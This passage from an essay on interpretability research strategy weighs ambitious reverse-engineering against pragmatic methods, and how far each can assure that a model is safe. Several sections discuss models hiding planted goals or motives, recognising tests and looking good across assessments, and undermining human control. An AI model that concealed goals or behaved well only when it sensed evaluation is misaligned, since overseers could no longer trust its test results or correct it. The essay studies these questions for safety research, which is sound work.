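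This test is much harder than the correlation score that Cunningham and colleagues used. At the middle setting, about 39 of the 131,072 features in Anthropic's one-layer model were active at once. If the explanations wrongly predicted activity 0.1% of the time, about 131 features would switch on by mistake, more than three times the number that should be active. The model might then produce nonsense even if each explanation looked excellent by itself.

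The second measure is circuit faithfulness, meaning that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. Gao would test this with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's quotation circuit supposedly records only whether the opening mark was single or double. Researchers could replace its value with the value from any other text that has the same kind of mark. If the model then performed worse, the neuron must have been carrying other information that the model used.

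Gao says the strongest measures researchers can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero. One likely reason is that a strict test replaces many parts of the model at once, so small errors build up. If each of 32 layers kept 90% of the useful information, only about 3% would be left (0.9³²). A model with so much damage may do no better than one whose explained parts are fixed at their average values, the baseline that is usually scored as zero.

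An explanation that scores zero may therefore still have value, because the test can't yet distinguish good explanations from bad ones. OpenAI's sparse circuits passed only a weaker test than full causal scrubbing, and Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from his models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. He hopes its mechanisms will contain recurring patterns that help researchers explain a model like GPT-2, and then larger ones. Under its current approach, DeepMind would give such a project little credit, because it holds work on small models to a higher standard and wants a convincing link to safety. If Gao is right that each model helps explain the next, the benefit for safety might appear only after several steps that each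 look useless.

### High scores without insight

The pragmatic approach could also change which discoveries researchers pursue, even if they keep studying models' internals. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh imagines scoring projects in two ways, by whether they taught people something about how a model works and by whether they improved a result such as the detection of deception. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of examining activations, but then compete on the second score with people who only write prompts. Projects that outperform prompting continue, and the others stop, regardless of what they revealed about the model.

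A field that continues only the projects that beat a simple baseline could lose most of its insights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 projects produce a real insight. Six of those 20 (30%) beat the baseline, as do 20 of the other 80 (25%). Among the 26 projects that continue, the share with an insight is 23%, up only slightly from 20%, but the field has dropped 14 of the 20 projects that produced one.

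The loss would be smaller if understanding a model made a project much more likely to win, as Marks assumes in arguing for practical tests, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the tests on planted goals, prefilling and similar black-box methods often did best, although they explain nothing about how the model stores a goal. Keeping only the methods that won would have favoured them over most white-box tools.

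Yogesh uses natural language autoencoders as an example of work that may neither improve understanding nor prove useful, because their descriptions can be false and are hard to trace. This is too harsh about their usefulness, since they helped in Anthropic's auditing game. The description of activation oracles as a learned interface is fairer, because someone can get a useful answer from one without learning how the model derived the information.

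DeepMind's team answers that a proxy task, such as an auditing game, can itself be about understanding. Researchers can also make it harder to solve the task just by reading the model's answers. For example, they might hide the model's outputs from the investigators and show them only to a weaker model, to imitate a future in which people can't judge a very capable system's answers themselves.

The team also distinguishes methods from explanations. Someone who proposes a method has to compare it with simpler ones, while someone who proposes an explanation can instead make a non-obvious prediction and check whether it comes true. This is a good answer to yogesh, because an explanation doesn't have to outperform prompting. But the team still wants the explanation to matter for safety, so a correct account of how a small model counts brackets might not qualify.

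A correct prediction is weak evidence that an explanation is right if anyone who had read the model's answers could have guessed the same thing. A better test would give one group the explanation and another group only examples of the model's behaviour, then ask both to predict what the model will do in new situations. The difference between their scores would measure what the explanation added. *Would this change your answer?* used a similar design, and the tools for reading activations added nothing, so a fair test of understanding can still disappoint interpretability researchers.

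Yogesh concludes that people should commit either to understanding the model or to improving its results. A team could do both by recording its progress on each separately. The danger to alignment is greatest when a manager or reviewer decides which work continues by looking only at the progress on results.

### Ruling out faults that nobody has found

The most serious possible loss is assurance that a model is safe. Showing that a model has no dangerous fault requires evidence about everything it might do. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 of Anthropic's honeypots. Even if it had recognised none of them as tests, this result couldn't confidently rule out misbehaviour in 2% of such situations, because even a model that misbehaved in 3% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.97¹⁰⁰). The result would be even weaker evidence about situations unlike the ones tested.

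Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for the second claim, which concern earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic says that two of these arguments individually make such misalignment unlikely, and that the other two make it only somewhat unlikely.

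Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and two reassuring findings are each a quarter as likely in a misaligned model as in an aligned one. Together they reduce the chance to about 1.5% if they are independent, but only to about 6% if the second would always appear with the first. A model that recognises tests could cause this problem, because it might look good in several assessments at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

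The evaluation group METR assessed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it asked for only minor changes and redacted nothing. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the argument that the risk is low will get weaker as models become more capable.

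Cotra (2026) describes a similar gap in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents its fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing to find what those tests miss.

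An interpretability tool can be useful for finding faults but may provide almost no assurance that a model has none. Agents using a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in Anthropic's auditing game in at most 15% of runs. If there is a 10% chance that a new model has such a motive, and the tool would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm, an investigation that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has the motive only to 8.6%. A tool that found 90% of hidden motives would lower it to 1.1%. Repeating the investigation helps, unless the tool keeps missing the motive for the same reason.

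The best argument for continuing to aim at full understanding is that it could help show that a model has no faults. With something close to the MRI that Amodei hoped for, a clean scan would be much stronger evidence of this than a clean audit is today. If the field gave up on that goal, researchers might get steadily better at finding faults but never be able to say that none remained.

In the leading comment on Gao's post, a reader replies that full understanding is probably unattainable. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, the reader thinks a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. Looking up only what matters for one question at a time doesn't solve this, because to be certain of the answer, the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, which means examining everything.

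A weaker goal would be an explanation that falls short of proof but is much more reliable than pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this and now thinks it is hard in practice too. One obstacle is self-repair, which Wang's team found in GPT-2 small when they removed some heads and others took over. Another is that some attention heads work against the model's answer, so removing a part can have a misleading effect. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this weaker goal ambitious.

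A mathematician in the same discussion raised a different possibility, that researchers might find a good explanation for each small group of inputs but no single explanation that holds for all of them. Someone relying on these explanations for safety would have to show that the groups together cover every situation that matters, which is the original problem again.

DeepMind's team thinks neural networks contain some readable structure, which drives most of their important behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore these rules, or to put a limit on how much they can matter. Ignoring them is reasonable for someone who wants to know why a model usually does something. But assurance requires the limit, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on the unexplained rules.

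These objections make a complete guarantee look very unlikely, but deeper understanding could still be useful for assurance. Improving a tool from finding 15% of hidden motives to finding 90% would be extremely valuable, and wouldn't require a full account of the network. Nobody knows whether ambitious research would get there sooner than gradual improvements to practical tools. The commenter who doubts that full understanding is possible still wants ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seem more likely than other work to apply to very different AI systems.

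### The worry that understanding speeds up AI

Some people fear that basic interpretability research may do harm if it succeeds. Segerie warned that successful safety applications could also help developers build more capable AI. Anyone who reads a paper can use its findings about how networks work, and far more people are trying to make AI more capable than to make it safe.

Potts's defence of the field is evidence for this worry, because he cites improvements to models as proof that interpretability is useful. Besides the state-space models that followed from induction heads, he mentions register tokens in image models. Researchers had noticed that some image transformers stored information about the whole picture in dull patches of background, such as plain sky. This observation about the models' internals led fairly directly to better models, because researchers then gave them a few blank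 tokens to store the information in instead.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. H3 did not replace the transformer, and the largest gains in AI have also come from more computing power and data. Interpretability may have sped up progress a little, but the known examples don't suggest that progress depended on it. The case for caution would be stronger if researchers understood models' reasoning well enough to design better models, which would be a much larger advance than any on Potts's list.

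In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter raised this worry about Ngo's praise of curiosity, asking whether curiosity had driven most of the progress that now makes AI dangerous. Ngo answered that the first AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set that goal aside to improve benchmark scores. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past, and suggested checking whether researchers were slow to adopt deep learning because it offered so little insight into thinking.

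The shift to practical work doesn't clearly reduce this danger. Tools for debugging a model or removing harmful training examples can improve its abilities more directly than finding a circuit in GPT-2 small can. DeepMind's rule that a project should serve a safety goal offers some protection by giving people a reason to turn down work that would mainly help capabilities. But a company can still use the resulting tool for any purpose.

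### When many researchers make the same choice

If basic science is as overcrowded as DeepMind's team believes, practical work may be the better choice for the next researcher, even one who fully agrees with Bau and Gao. Bau asked his audience to keep doing basic science, and Gao complained that people had declared ambitious interpretability dead too soon, but neither argues that every researcher should do basic science.

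DeepMind's team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether too many researchers work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular. It thinks most researchers prefer curiosity-driven work, but that category is broader. For example, a student who explores a chatbot's odd habits for fun is following curiosity without trying to explain a whole network. The field could therefore have too much curiosity-driven work even if very few people work on Gao's problem.

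Decisions that each make sense can also have a bad combined effect. Suppose five teams do ambitious work, and each has a 60% chance of dropping it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five drop it is about 8%. If they all read the same disappointing results and respond alike, it could be as high as 60%. Interpretability researchers are a small group who read each other's papers, so the second case may be closer to the truth. By December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic had also changed its priorities, though it kept some basic research.

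Some of these losses would be hard for a field to reverse. A researcher can return to an old topic after a year, but students learn what to work on from the people around them. Ngo's larger complaint is about other parts of AI safety, where he says many people no longer even try to solve alignment. He fears that the next generation will give up on understanding intelligence without knowing what it is giving up. He thinks ambitious interpretability was trying to do the science needed for that understanding, while the pragmatic version aims at engineering and could drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

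That drift is not inevitable, and persuading a company to delay a dangerous model would be very valuable. Shah thinks engineering work can reduce the risk substantially, and he doesn't accept that people must understand intelligence from first principles to be safe. But even someone who agrees with him could want a few teams to keep trying to reach that understanding, because funding them costs little compared with the loss if he is wrong. A funder could pay those teams for long enough that they don't have to justify their work every two weeks. Other researchers could then follow DeepMind's advice with less risk that everyone would leave the problem at once.
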